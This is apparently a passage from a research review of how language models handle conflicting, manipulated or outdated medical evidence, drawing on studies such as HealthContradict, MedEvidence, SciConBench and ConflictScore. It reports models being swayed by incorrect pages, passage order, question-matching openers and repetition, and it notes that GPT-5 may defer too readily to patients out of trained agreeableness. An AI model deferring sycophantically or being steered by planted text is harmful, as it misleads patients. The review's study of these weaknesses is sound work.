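| Incorrect page | 42.5% (34.2–56.2) | 46 points | 64.5% |
| Both, correct first | 82.5% (70.5–91.1) | 8 points | 94.5% |
| Both, incorrect first | 71.4% (61.5–81.5) | 17 points | 81.1% |

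A correct page raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, while an incorrect page lowered it by 40. The difference is partly arithmetic, since a model that is already right 82% of the time has more room to fall than to rise. But with an incorrect page, the average model was right less than half the time on questions that it mostly got right from memory.

Supplying both sides didn't help the small models much either. With the correct page first, they were no more accurate on average than with no page, and with the incorrect page first, they were 11 points less accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 17 points with both pages in the better order and by about 4 in the worse one. Retrieving a page from each side may therefore help only a model that can identify the better page.

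Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, released in 2026, was the most accurate model without a page, but an incorrect page also hurt it most, reducing its accuracy from 87.2% to 36.5%. It may have been better than the other models at following the instruction to use the supplied text. If so, training a model to follow its sources closely, which normally helps prevent invented facts, would make it more dependent on the quality of those sources.

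Reversing the order of the same two pages changed 18.6% of answers on average, with a range of 11% to 25% across models. The only options were "yes" and "no", so every change turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Accuracy fell by 11.1 points when the incorrect page moved to the front, so about 15% of answers must have gone from right to wrong and about 4% from wrong to right (15 + 4 ≈ 19 and 15 − 4 = 11).

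This also means that a model's average accuracy can look stable even when its individual answers are not. When the order changed, Qwen3.5-9B lost only 2.1 points of accuracy, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but 11.4% of its answers changed. Most of these changes cancelled out in the average, but a person who asked one of those questions would still get a different answer depending on the order.

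### How sure the models were

A model that relied on a bad page would do less harm if it became less confident. Han and colleagues checked whether this happens by measuring calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. They took each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", and sorted the answers into ten bands from least to most confident. In each band, they compared the average confidence with the share of correct answers. The confidence gap in the table is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

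The gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 percentage points with a correct page and 46 with an incorrect one. A model that was 90% sure of every answer but right only 44% of the time would have a 46-point gap.

The researchers also checked whether the models were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 81% of the time when the models had a correct page and 67% with no page, but only 48% with an incorrect page, about the same as guessing. A developer couldn't filter out wrong answers in that condition by discarding those with low confidence, so Han and colleagues built a separate score to help models decide when to decline a question.

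When the models already had the correct page, adding an incorrect one lowered their average confidence by 5 or 6 points, depending on the order, but accuracy fell further, by 9 or 20 points. Adding a correct page in front of an incorrect one made four of the six models more confident, even though their evidence now conflicted. Their confidence seems to have mostly reflected how strongly they favored one page over the other, and very little the disagreement between the pages.

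The models differed widely around these averages, though. With the incorrect page first, four models had confidence gaps of 21 to 26 points, but Qwen3.5-9B and the medical model Meditron3-8B had gaps of only 4 and 2 points. Even a small model can therefore avoid poor calibration when pages conflict.

In one example, Han and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, another small model, whether exercise can lower cholesterol. It answered yes when the correct page came first and no when the incorrect page did. Its confidence rounded to 100% both times.

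The correct page in this example recommends workouts because they raise HDL, the protective type of cholesterol, and lower triglycerides, another fat in the blood. The incorrect page says that exercise strengthens the heart but doesn't "directly" lower cholesterol. A careful reader could accept most of both pages and explain which blood fats exercise affects. That answer would be more useful than a yes or no, but the test didn't allow it.

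### Does the first page always win?

All six models in the study by Han and colleagues were more accurate when the correct page came first. The earlier study by Zhang and colleagues didn't find this pattern in every model. Of the eight models tested, four, including GPT-4o, did clearly better with the correct page first, two did better with it second, and two showed almost no difference.

Zhang and colleagues' own example shows the opposite pattern from the cholesterol one. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, whether cell phones can cause cancer. The recorded answer is no. The model answered correctly when the correct page came second and incorrectly when it came first. In these prompts, the pages come between the question and the answer, so the first page is next to the question and the second is next to the answer. Either position could plausibly give a page an advantage.

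The two studies also got different results for the same models. Both tested Llama-3.1-8B and Meditron3-8B, a version of it with further medical training, on the same 920 pairs and with the same basic prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that the order of the pages made no difference to Meditron3-8B, which scored 60.8% with an incorrect page. Han and colleagues found that order changed its accuracy by 7 percentage points, and that it scored only 42.8% with an incorrect page. A correct page lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 77.9% to 70.0% in the earlier study but raised it in the later one.

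The most likely reason is formatting, since Han and colleagues formatted their prompts as chat messages where a model supported it, and the earlier team doesn't describe doing so. If a change that small can move a score by 18 points, the exact figure for any one model means little. The main pattern is more reliable, because an incorrect page lowered accuracy in 13 of the 14 tests that the two teams ran. The exception was a very small model that got only about a third of the answers right even without a page.

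Medical training may give models some protection against incorrect pages. Zhang and colleagues took the questions each model had answered correctly from memory and counted how often an incorrect page changed the answer. This happened 58.7% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B and 31.9% with its medical version, Meditron3-8B. But the medical version of Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate than the original when given an incorrect page (41.5% compared with 54.7%).

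### More than two passages

The experiment by Javadi and colleagues, described earlier, resembled a real search system more closely because the models received five PubMed abstracts at a time.

The researchers' software looked for conflicts by comparing the sentences of two abstracts and keeping the sentence pairs with similar subjects. A second model then estimated the probability that one sentence in each pair contradicted the other, and the highest probability became the score for the two abstracts. The table lists each model's score for shared wording with the official medicine leaflet.

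| Model | Best-ranked abstracts | Least contradictory | Most contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.163 | 0.140 | 0.131 |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B | 0.156 | 0.137 | 0.134 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.154 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.114 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.060 |

All five models scored lowest with the most contradictory abstracts, but only 2% to 6% lower than with the least contradictory ones. This is a far smaller effect than in HealthContradict. One reason may be that the scores measure word overlap, and an answer can reverse a leaflet's advice by adding "not" while still sharing nearly all of its wording.

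Even the comparison group, the least contradictory set of abstracts for each question, may have contained some disagreement, because more than half of the abstracts had an average contradiction score above 0.6 out of 1. But the software probably overstates how often medical papers conflict. It takes the highest score from all the sentence pairs, so one mismatch, such as between sentences about different doses or patients, is enough to produce a high score. These results neither confirm nor rule out a large effect of contradiction on whether an answer is right.

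### What makes a page convincing to a model?

Wan and colleagues studied what determines which passage a model follows when two disagree. They tested several models that are now old, including LLaMA-2, GPT-4 and Claude Instant. They had GPT-4 write questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find passages for both sides. They then gave a model one passage from each side and asked for a yes or a no, showing each pair in both orders. A passage's win rate was the share of these trials in which the model's answer agreed with it.

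For every model except GPT-4, the best predictor of a win was how closely the passage matched the question in meaning. Readability and the variety of words in a passage made no difference.

Wan and colleagues then edited the passages to see what would change the win rate. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a more neutral tone made no difference or made the passage less convincing. Adding an opening sentence that repeated the question and said the text was about it made the passage substantially more convincing, although the sentence added no evidence.

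Ignoring the added references may have been reasonable, since a language model had inserted them and a system that gave more weight to any text with citations would be easy to manipulate. Preferring a passage that addresses the question is also sensible, up to a point. But a search engine has already selected passages for relevance, so a page written to match popular questions gains an advantage both when the system retrieves it and when the model reads it.

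Careful scientific writing tends to score poorly on this measure. VIVID's abstract uses the phrase "cumulative incidence of healthcare utilization", which hardly anyone would type into a search box. HealthDay's closing advice, under the heading "What This Means For You", mentions vitamin D, brain fog and COVID-19 in a single sentence. That sentence is probably a much closer match for a question about whether vitamin D helps with brain fog after COVID, though it describes the trial less well.

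Wan and colleagues removed web addresses and dates from their passages, so the models often couldn't tell a government page from a blog. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested the effect of naming the source, using invented sources so that real reputations would not affect the results. The 13 open-weight models it tested preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating a claim from the less credible sources could reverse this preference. Schuster also developed a method that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

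Repetition is common in health news. Mass General Brigham's press release on VIVID quotes the trial's senior author, JoAnn Manson, on a "promising signal for long COVID", and the articles from CIDRAP, HealthDay and Neuroscience News repeat the quotation. A system that retrieved all four pages would have four sources for one result from one trial, and a model that counts pages would give that result far too much weight.

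Preferring official sources doesn't guarantee a right answer either. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), another study of how models respond to conflicting evidence, warns against treating sensitivity to such cues as a measure of factual accuracy. On a contested question, two government agencies may disagree, or an agency's page may predate the latest review.

### Would this happen in a public product?

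Small models giving one-word answers differ greatly from the systems that most people use. Han and colleagues gave their six models no chance to compare the pages before answering, and switched off reasoning mode in two of them so that they could score all six the same way. A leading model that can reason at length might notice that one page is a sales pitch. GPT-4o's results also suggest that stronger models can resist a bad page better, although page order still changed its accuracy by 13 points.

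Newer large models can still change their answers when given contradictory information, at least in a related test. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) describes medical cases in which a patient's statements conflicted with clinical data. Contradictory information changed GPT-5's answer in nine cases, and in five of these, three other leading models all kept the correct answer. The paper suggests that training GPT-5 to be agreeable made it too likely to accept what patients say, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. A model may also have better reasons to defer to a patient's statement than to a web page. Still, the result suggests that leading models differ, so a good score for one is weak evidence about the others.

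Public products also write paragraphs, which leaves room to mention both sides. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, examined whether models do this. They gave GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and the open model Qwen3-32B sets of conflicting web pages on 100 general topics and asked for three-paragraph reports. They split each report into claims and checked every claim against every page. About half of the claims had at least one page supporting them and at least one contradicting them (51% for Mini, 53% for Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B).

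Asking the models to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts hardly changed this. Mini's figure fell from 51.3% to 50.4%, and to 50.2% with more detailed instructions. Those instructions made Qwen3-32B's figure slightly worse.

These figures probably make the reports look more one-sided than they were. If a report describes one study that found a benefit and another that found none, the method may split this into two claims and count both as conflicting, even though the report is balanced. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call the results suggestive. A claim also counts as conflicting if a single unreliable page disagrees with it. The researchers asked for a report about a topic, such as aspartame, rather than an answer to the disputed question, so some reports may not have needed to discuss the dispute. Mini and Nano are also the small versions of GPT-5.4.

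Liu and colleagues also give an example from Perplexity, a public AI search engine. In September 2025 they asked it, "Should we all get vaccinated?" It answered that everyone should and didn't mention exceptions such as severe allergies, although some of the pages it had retrieved discussed them. This is only one answer, but it shows that a system can retrieve a qualification and still leave it out.

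Public products also use more pages, which protects against hearing from only one side. Suppose 70% of the pages on a question lean towards no and 30% lean towards yes. If a system picks three pages at random, the chance that they all lean the same way is 37% (0.7³ + 0.3³). With nine pages, about the average for an AI Overview, the chance falls to 4%.

But this calculation holds only if the pages are independent. If the nine pages come from three press releases, the chance of a one-sided set returns to 37%. Search engines also don't pick pages at random. A search such as "benefits of vitamin D for COVID" will mostly return pages that describe benefits, however many the system reads.

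The answer key is the hardest part of these results to apply to contested questions. HealthContradict counts an answer as wrong if it disagrees with the recorded one, but questions such as whether vitamin D prevents a few colds have no recorded answer, so a 40-point fall in accuracy has no clear meaning for such questions.

The reversal test doesn't have this problem. If a model answers yes after reading two pages in one order and no after reading them in the other, at least one answer misrepresents the evidence, because the evidence was the same both times. Researchers can run the test on vitamin D without knowing whether vitamin D works. A model that passes could still be wrong in both orders, for example by always siding with the page that best matches the question.

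## Can language models weigh conflicting studies as expert reviewers do?

Language models do not reliably weigh conflicting studies as expert reviewers do. They do well when all the studies agree, but badly when reviewers have concluded that the evidence is too weak to support an answer. Newer models score higher, but the best one in a September 2026 test matched fewer than half of the Cochrane reviewers' conclusions.

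### Why reviewers don't just count studies

Suppose three equally large trials of a supplement each find an odds ratio of 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 1.10. Each interval includes 1, so each paper reports no significant effect. Someone who counts studies would see three against the supplement and none in favor, and conclude that it doesn't work.

Together, the three trials are fairly good evidence of a benefit, although each separately "found nothing." Reviewers pool trials on a logarithmic scale, where the interval extends equally far on both sides of the estimate. The logarithm of 0.74 is −0.30, and each trial's interval extends 0.39 each way. Pooling triples the data, which divides that distance by the square root of three, to 0.23. Converting −0.30 ± 0.23 back to odds ratios leaves the estimate at 0.74 and gives an interval from 0.59 to 0.93.

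Real trials differ in size. The simplest weighting method gives one trial four times the weight of another if its confidence interval is half as wide on the logarithmic scale.

This calculation works only if the trials are separate. If a reviewer counts one of these trials twice because two papers reported it, the interval shrinks from 0.50–1.10 to 0.56–0.98, and the result becomes "significant" without any new data.

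The simplest method also assumes that the trials measure the same effect. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a Cochrane analysis of two large trials of a cholera vaccine. The risk ratio was 0.24 (0.19 to 0.30) in one trial and 0.55 (0.41 to 0.74) in the other. Both trials found a clear benefit, but their intervals don't overlap. If Cochrane's reviewers had assumed a single true effect, they would have got about 0.32 (0.27 to 0.38). They allowed for the disagreement instead and got 0.36 (0.16 to 0.81), with a wider interval than either trial's. A second study can therefore make a careful answer less certain, even when it also finds a benefit.

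Pooling trials doesn't correct the flaws in a badly run one, so reviewers also judge each trial's risk of bias. They find where a paper describes, for example, how the researchers assigned people to groups and how many dropped out, then compare these passages with written criteria and rate the risk as low, high or "some concerns". *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) breaks this procedure into steps for language models. Reviewers then use the risk-of-bias ratings to help rate the evidence as a whole with GRADE.

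Software can already do most of the arithmetic involved in combining studies. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that pools results, checks whether small trials report larger effects, and repeats the analysis, leaving out a different study each time. It is harder to test whether a model can judge how much a study proves.

### The same studies, different conclusions

Polzak and colleagues built a benchmark, MedEvidence, to test whether models that read the same studies as Cochrane's reviewers would reach the same conclusions. Three annotators turned statements from 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions. One is whether a device fitted in the heart is better than, worse than or equal to medical therapy at preventing strokes. The annotators kept a question only if the studies reporting the necessary figures carried at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis.

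Each model received the relevant studies, as full papers where licences allowed and otherwise as abstracts. It then chose one of five answers:

- higher
- lower
- no difference
- uncertain effect, meaning that the reviewers analysed the data but couldn't reach a conclusion
- insufficient data, meaning that no study had enough data to analyse

The researchers tested 24 models. DeepSeek V3 scored highest, at 62.4% (95% confidence interval 56% to 68%), and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. A model that always answered "no difference" would have scored about 33%, judging by the label counts in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same questions. On 53 of the questions, every model was wrong. Models that reason at length had no consistent advantage, and further training on medical text usually lowered the score.

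DeepSeek V3 got 92% of answers right when all the studies agreed with the reviewers' conclusion and 41% when none did. This gap is partly circular because Polzak and colleagues measured agreement by giving DeepSeek V3 one study at a time and checking whether its answer matched the reviewers', so a study the model misread counted as disagreement. The 41% may even be a good sign. In the three-trial example above, no single trial supports the right conclusion, so a model can only reach it by combining them.

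Accuracy also rose steadily with the reviewers' certainty in the evidence. Models did worst on questions where the right answer was "uncertain effect". They rarely chose that answer and often chose "no difference" instead, which is the same mistake as shortening "no significant effect" to "does not work". Their poor performance on these questions probably explains part of the trend, because the questions mostly involve the weakest evidence.

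One question compared daily COVID-19 testing with ten days of isolation for school contacts of infected people. The evidence was a single trial, which the models could read in full. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because the confidence interval was wide and test data for staff were available from only 76% of control schools and 83% of intervention schools. All 24 models got the question wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" based on a ratio of 0.96, but the interval of 0.75 to 1.22 allows for anything from 25% fewer infections to 22% more. That ratio also covered only infections with symptoms, although the question asked about all infections.

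No model reached 60% even on questions with only one study, so conflict between studies can't be the only difficulty. Polzak and colleagues blame the models' lack of scientific scepticism towards weak findings.

They tried to correct this with a more detailed prompt, instructing the model to act as a Cochrane author, summarise each study's design and population, grade the study using a table of evidence levels, and then answer from its summaries. The five weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's score fell by nearly 20%, and accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. The prompt may not have been a fair test of expert methods, because its table mostly grades studies by type, which does little to help a model spot missing data, and a model answering from its own summaries may have left out important details.

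Mo and colleagues tested models' scepticism by replacing the treatment in 203 MedEvidence questions, and in the accompanying studies, with something else, such as a made-up word, a SIM card or heroin. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini, mostly gave the same answers as before. One suggested that "SIM card" might refer to some flat, possibly absorbable material. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, each model's share of "uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points on average. The questions asked what the supplied studies showed, so a model could correctly report the result of a fictional trial without endorsing heroin, but a patient reading the answer would want a warning.

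### Have newer models improved?

The models tested in MedEvidence are now old. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tests newer ones on a harder task, in which they have to find the studies themselves. The questions in its benchmark, SciConBench, are based on the objectives of more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews, and new reviews are added every month. The model searches the web and writes a one-paragraph answer, while a filter blocks Cochrane's own pages and anything published after the review. Without the filter, models often found the review and copied its conclusion.

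Another model then splits the paragraph into individual facts and compares them with the review. Precision is the share of the paragraph's facts that the review supports, with a penalty for any that it contradicts. Recall is the share of the reviewers' conclusions that the paragraph includes. The final score, F1, combines the two and ranges from 0 to 1.

In the first round, on 268 reviews, OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored highest, at 0.337. In September 2026, on 185 recent reviews, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.411, and the other six models, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The two rounds used different sets of reviews, so the size of the improvement is approximate.

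A true fact that the review doesn't mention lowers precision just as an invented one does, so a score of 0.411 doesn't mean that 59% of the answer is wrong. The reviewers' conclusions contained about 10 facts each, while GPT-5.1's answers, for example, contained about 53. The reviews contradicted only 4.5% of GPT-5.1's facts, but its answers were so long that 81% of them contained at least one contradicted fact.

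The types of mistakes models make may be more informative than their scores. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of models at work and found failures in combining the evidence in 18 and in finding or choosing sources in six. Some models presented "very uncertain" evidence as firmer than it was, and some invented effect sizes.

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) also found that retrieval wasn't the main problem. The study asked models to write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of them, scored about 3.2 out of 5 whether it was given the right abstracts or had to search for them among 25,000. It scored 2.9 with no abstracts, so the evidence added little.

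Models also seem to be poor at stating how strong the evidence for a claim is. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open-weight models to grade the evidence for medical claims on a four-level scale, and their grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical tool could partly predict the correct grades from the models' internal activity, mostly based on the wording of the claims. But most of the "correct" grades came from an automatic score for single trials, not from expert reviewers, and the models were given only the claims, not the studies.

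Models do better when they can read the paper. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on papers about microbes and cancer, and found that most of their ratings of evidence strength matched the expert consensus or were one level away. One level can still matter, since it separates moderate certainty from low on the GRADE scale. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed completely with human reviewers about whether 17 rheumatology papers met basic formatting standards, but less often about complex points of method.

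### One trial, two papers

Researchers often publish several papers about one trial, so a system that retrieves five papers may have evidence from only two or three trials. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models account for this overlap. For a claim about the migraine drug erenumab, they gave GPT-5.5 the main report of the STRIVE trial and two possible additions, a later analysis of STRIVE and the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

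When the researchers asked which addition came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 was right in all ten attempts. In separate conversations, they added only the later STRIVE paper and asked the model to assess the evidence for the claim. It marked the paper as independent support in all five attempts. The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a kidney treatment. GPT-5.5 could identify the relationship between the papers when asked directly, but didn't take it into account when weighing the evidence.

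On two further topics, GPT-5.5 made the mistake in four out of five attempts. When the researchers labelled the papers by trial and told it to combine evidence by trial, it stopped making the mistake and still gave credit to the independent trial. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, kept making the mistake in every attempt. These results come from a handful of topics, so they don't show how common the problem is.

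In the same study, however, GPT-5.5 correctly set aside positive results about the wrong patients and recognised when a new study challenged a claim. In one test, the first evidence linked vitamin D plus calcium to fewer falls among older adults. Krishna and colleagues then added a trial in which people who took one large dose a year fell more often. GPT-5.5 identified the conflict in all five attempts.

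### Does the answer admit the disagreement?

A model might weigh the studies well and still hide their disagreement from the reader. Liu and colleagues' ConflictScore method tries to measure this. Its first score is the share of claims with sources on both sides, which was about half in the reports described earlier. Its second score averages, across claims, the share of contradicting sources among those that take a side. If seven pages support a claim and three contradict it, that claim's share is 0.3.

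The method is fairly reliable. In a check on 2,293 examples with known answers, it was right 93% of the time about whether the sources conflicted. The researchers examined 50 of its apparent labelling errors and found that 28 were mistakes in the answer key.

Asking for balance changed the second score as little as it changed the first. Even with the more detailed instructions, GPT-5.4-Mini's second score fell only from 0.146 to 0.141.

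Pointing out the specific conflicts helped more. Liu and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, showed them where their sources disagreed, and let them answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it was only told to consider the evidence carefully. On the questions where the method had detected a conflict, the model corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right ones to wrong. Part of the gain may come from having a second try, which the model didn't get in the instruction-only comparison. GPT-4.1-mini improved by only one percentage point.

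### The risk of false balance

ConflictScore treats all sources as equal, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If nine pages say that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine doesn't cause autism and one says that it does, the sentence "The vaccine does not cause autism" counts as a conflicting claim. Because a source counts as support even if it backs only part of a claim, a model can remove the conflict and get a better score by writing "Most sources find no link, but others report one", which is less helpful to a parent.

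The second score distinguishes one dissenting page from an even split, but it still depends on the number of pages, and many pages can make the same false claim. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it. After seeing the conflicts in its sources, it changed its answer because several official-looking pages said that chewing was illegal. The researchers also had a model rate each source's trustworthiness before answering again, but this raised accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

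A system could better distinguish an unresolved dispute from a settled question by checking whether the disagreement remains after a reviewer's usual steps. It could group the pages by study, so that ten articles about one trial count once, and then set aside the studies with serious flaws. It could also check whether the remaining results really conflict or merely fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance. If competent reviews still differ, the answer should mention the dispute.

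These steps would remove the support for the claim that vaccines cause autism, however many pages repeat it. The dispute over vitamin D and respiratory infections would remain, because the pooled evidence is consistent with either a small benefit or none. The dispute over zinc lozenges would also remain, because the trials disagree.

This check would be only as good as the system's judgement of study quality, and models seem to lack that skill. Following the current medical consensus instead would work on most questions, but always following it would have meant supporting 395 practices in Tayebi Arasteh's collection of claims that were standard until a randomised trial overturned them.

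### Are Cochrane's conclusions the right standard?

Most of these tests count a model as wrong when it disagrees with a published review. Experts dispute some of those reviews, including the one on zinc, and disagree about the judgements behind them. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) cites an earlier study of a risk-of-bias tool, which found low reliability between individual reviewers and even between pairs of reviewers, where each pair had first agreed on a rating. In Jung and colleagues' study, two doctors judged whether a Cochrane review supported, contradicted or didn't address a fact, and they agreed only 69% of the time.

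It would help to know how often a second team of reviewers, given the same studies, would match the first. Jung and colleagues say this is difficult to measure, partly because a Cochrane review can take more than two years. They instead submitted the reviewers' own conclusions, which scored 0.95. This shows that the scoring works, but not how well another expert would do. A score of 62% on MedEvidence is poor if a second team would agree with the first 95% of the time, but much closer to expert performance if it would agree only 75% of the time.

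Another flaw in the MedEvidence answer key is that annotators recorded reviewers' findings of "no significant difference" as "no difference". One question asked whether drainage after surgery changes how often patients develop lymphocysts (pockets of fluid). DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", noting that one study had results in both directions and the other found no significant difference. This was marked wrong because the reviewers had pooled the data and found no significant difference. That may be unfair to the model if the pooled confidence interval was wide enough to leave the effect uncertain.

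The vitamin D analyses aren't Cochrane reviews, but under this rule their recorded answer would change from "lower" in 2021 to "no difference" in 2025, even though the estimate barely changed. A model that answered "probably slightly lower" both times would be marked right in 2021 and wrong in 2025.

These problems make the overall scores hard to interpret, but some failures are still identifiable. In the school trial, the reviewers explained why the result was uncertain, and anyone can check their reasons against the paper. Whatever Cochrane concluded, it is an error to report an effect size that appears in none of the sources, or to count two papers about STRIVE, a single trial of erenumab for migraine prevention, as separate trials.

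## Do AI answers keep up when medical evidence changes?

AI answers can lag years behind the medical evidence, and giving the model a search engine only partly solves the problem. Sometimes the model still answers from its old training data. A search can also return an outdated page or a retracted paper. Even a model that receives the new evidence may use only part of it.

It helps to distinguish these failures because they need different fixes. Training a newer model doesn't stop a search from finding the wrong page, and a model can still misread the right page after the search improves.

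### Old knowledge in new models

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) used Cochrane reviews to test whether models have memorized outdated conclusions. They collected the abstracts of 16,501 reviews published between 2000 and early 2024. GPT-4o-mini turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of these, or a third. Two annotators checked all 512 by hand.

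One of these questions is whether probiotics protect very premature babies from necrotising enterocolitis, a serious bowel disease. In 2014 the reviewers wrote that the evidence "strongly supports a change in practice". By 2023 they rated its certainty as low to moderate and asked for more large, high-quality trials. When the researchers asked Mistral 24B, a model released in 2025, it answered that probiotics can prevent the disease and cited the 2014 review.

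Eight models answered the 512 questions from memory and gave the outdated verdict between 32% and 41% of the time. Picking one of the three verdicts at random would give the outdated one 33% of the time. The models' overall scores for the latest verdicts ranged from 26 to 35 out of 100, and random guessing would score about 33. Six models matched the old verdicts slightly better than the new ones, while Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 matched the new ones slightly better. The models couldn't reproduce Cochrane's current verdicts on these questions, but the scores are only weak evidence that they had memorised the old ones.

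The full set of 16,501 questions gives better evidence. The average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The models' training data ran until at least 2023, so its end date can't explain a drop that begins in 2017, but questions from newer reviews may be harder.

Repetition is a more likely explanation. OLMo 2's training data is public, so Vladika and colleagues could count how often each review's title appears in it. Older reviews appear more often, presumably because websites, news stories and other papers have had more time to repeat them. A model's training data may therefore contain both versions of a review but many more mentions of the old one.

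*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline with clinical guidelines. Its benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that changed between two versions of a guideline. One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, signs of diabetes and a fatty liver. She would not have counted as obese under the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2022 guideline, which required a BMI of at least 25. Under the 2024 guideline, a doctor can use her waist measurement to confirm excess fat, then diagnose clinical obesity because of her fatty liver and signs of diabetes.

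The options include the current recommendation, the outdated one, two answers that match neither, and "I do not know". GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both chose the current recommendation about 71% of the time. GPT-4.1 chose the outdated one 17% of the time, and GPT-5 chose it 15% of the time. The open models, which were mostly small, chose the current one 46% to 60% of the time.

Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the date a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in the training data, which fits the counts from OLMo 2. A company's stated "knowledge cutoff" can therefore mislead. A model with a 2026 cutoff may still have learned the 2017 findings on vitamin D much better than the 2025 ones.

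The models were also bad at identifying when advice was current. When asked for the recommendation in the older guideline, they were only a quarter to half as accurate as when asked for the current one. In another test, the researchers asked GPT-5 whether it agreed with an old and a new recommendation, and varied the year in the question from 2000 to 2026. Its answers switched at the right year in about 4% of cases. This matters even though few people want outdated advice, because a model that can't date the advice it has learned will have trouble detecting that newer advice has replaced it.

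### Does searching solve this?

The simplest remedy is to give the model newer sources. Vladika and colleagues searched PubMed for each of their 512 questions and added the abstract of the top result to the prompt. This raised five models' scores by 3 to 16 points, but the best model still scored only 42 out of 100. The search method was weak because the top result wasn't necessarily a review, or even recent.

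Guan and colleagues tested a stronger form of retrieval, in which the model could choose its own searches and use several medical databases. They connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to two such systems, ToolUniverse and Biomni. The table shows how often the models chose the current recommendation with these systems.

| Model | No search | With ToolUniverse | With Biomni |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.1% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
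| GPT-5 | 79.7% | 85.3% | 76.6% |

Only GPT-5's 5.6-point rise with ToolUniverse looks like a real improvement. The other changes are small enough to be due to chance. Search helped more with the older guidelines, where ToolUniverse raised GPT-5's accuracy from 38% to 52%.

One of the failures involved a question about follow-up after treatment for a rare digestive tumour. The system retrieved the right guideline along with other web pages, and the model answered incorrectly. Guan and colleagues attribute the error to conflicts between these sources. Missing text may also have contributed, because the abstract in the guideline's PubMed record doesn't include how often to see patients, and a system that read only the abstract would miss the updated recommendation.

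### Do search systems prefer new documents?

A preference for new documents would help with outdated pages, but it could also push aside stronger evidence. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models for this preference. Each model acted as a reranker, which sorts passages a search engine has already found. For each of 129 general web queries, the model first sorted 100 passages by relevance. The researchers then added an invented date to each passage, from 1926 for the top-ranked passage to 2025 for the lowest, and the model sorted them again. The top ten became newer by an average of 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries.

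In another experiment, four open models chose between two passages that human judges had rated as equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. The models switched to the other passage 9% to 25% of the time.

Both experiments probably overstate the preference for newer passages. The newest dates always went to the passages the model had ranked lowest, so even a random reshuffle would have made the top of the list newer. Repeating the experiments with the dates reversed would show how much of the change was random. The larger models' rankings usually changed less, which could mean that dates influenced them less or that their rankings were more stable in general.

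Evidence from current chatbots is less clear. In July 2026, Liu, Jin and colleagues (*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the questions behind 20 new Cochrane reviews. They told the chatbots to find individual studies, not reviews, and compared the results with the studies Cochrane's reviewers had included.

The median publication year was 2014 for the studies the chatbots found and 2009 for those they missed. But the studies they found were also larger and more often cited. After the researchers adjusted for size, citations and free access, publication year made no statistically significant difference. The confidence interval is still compatible with a modest preference for newer studies, with the odds of finding a study rising by up to 5% for each later year of publication.

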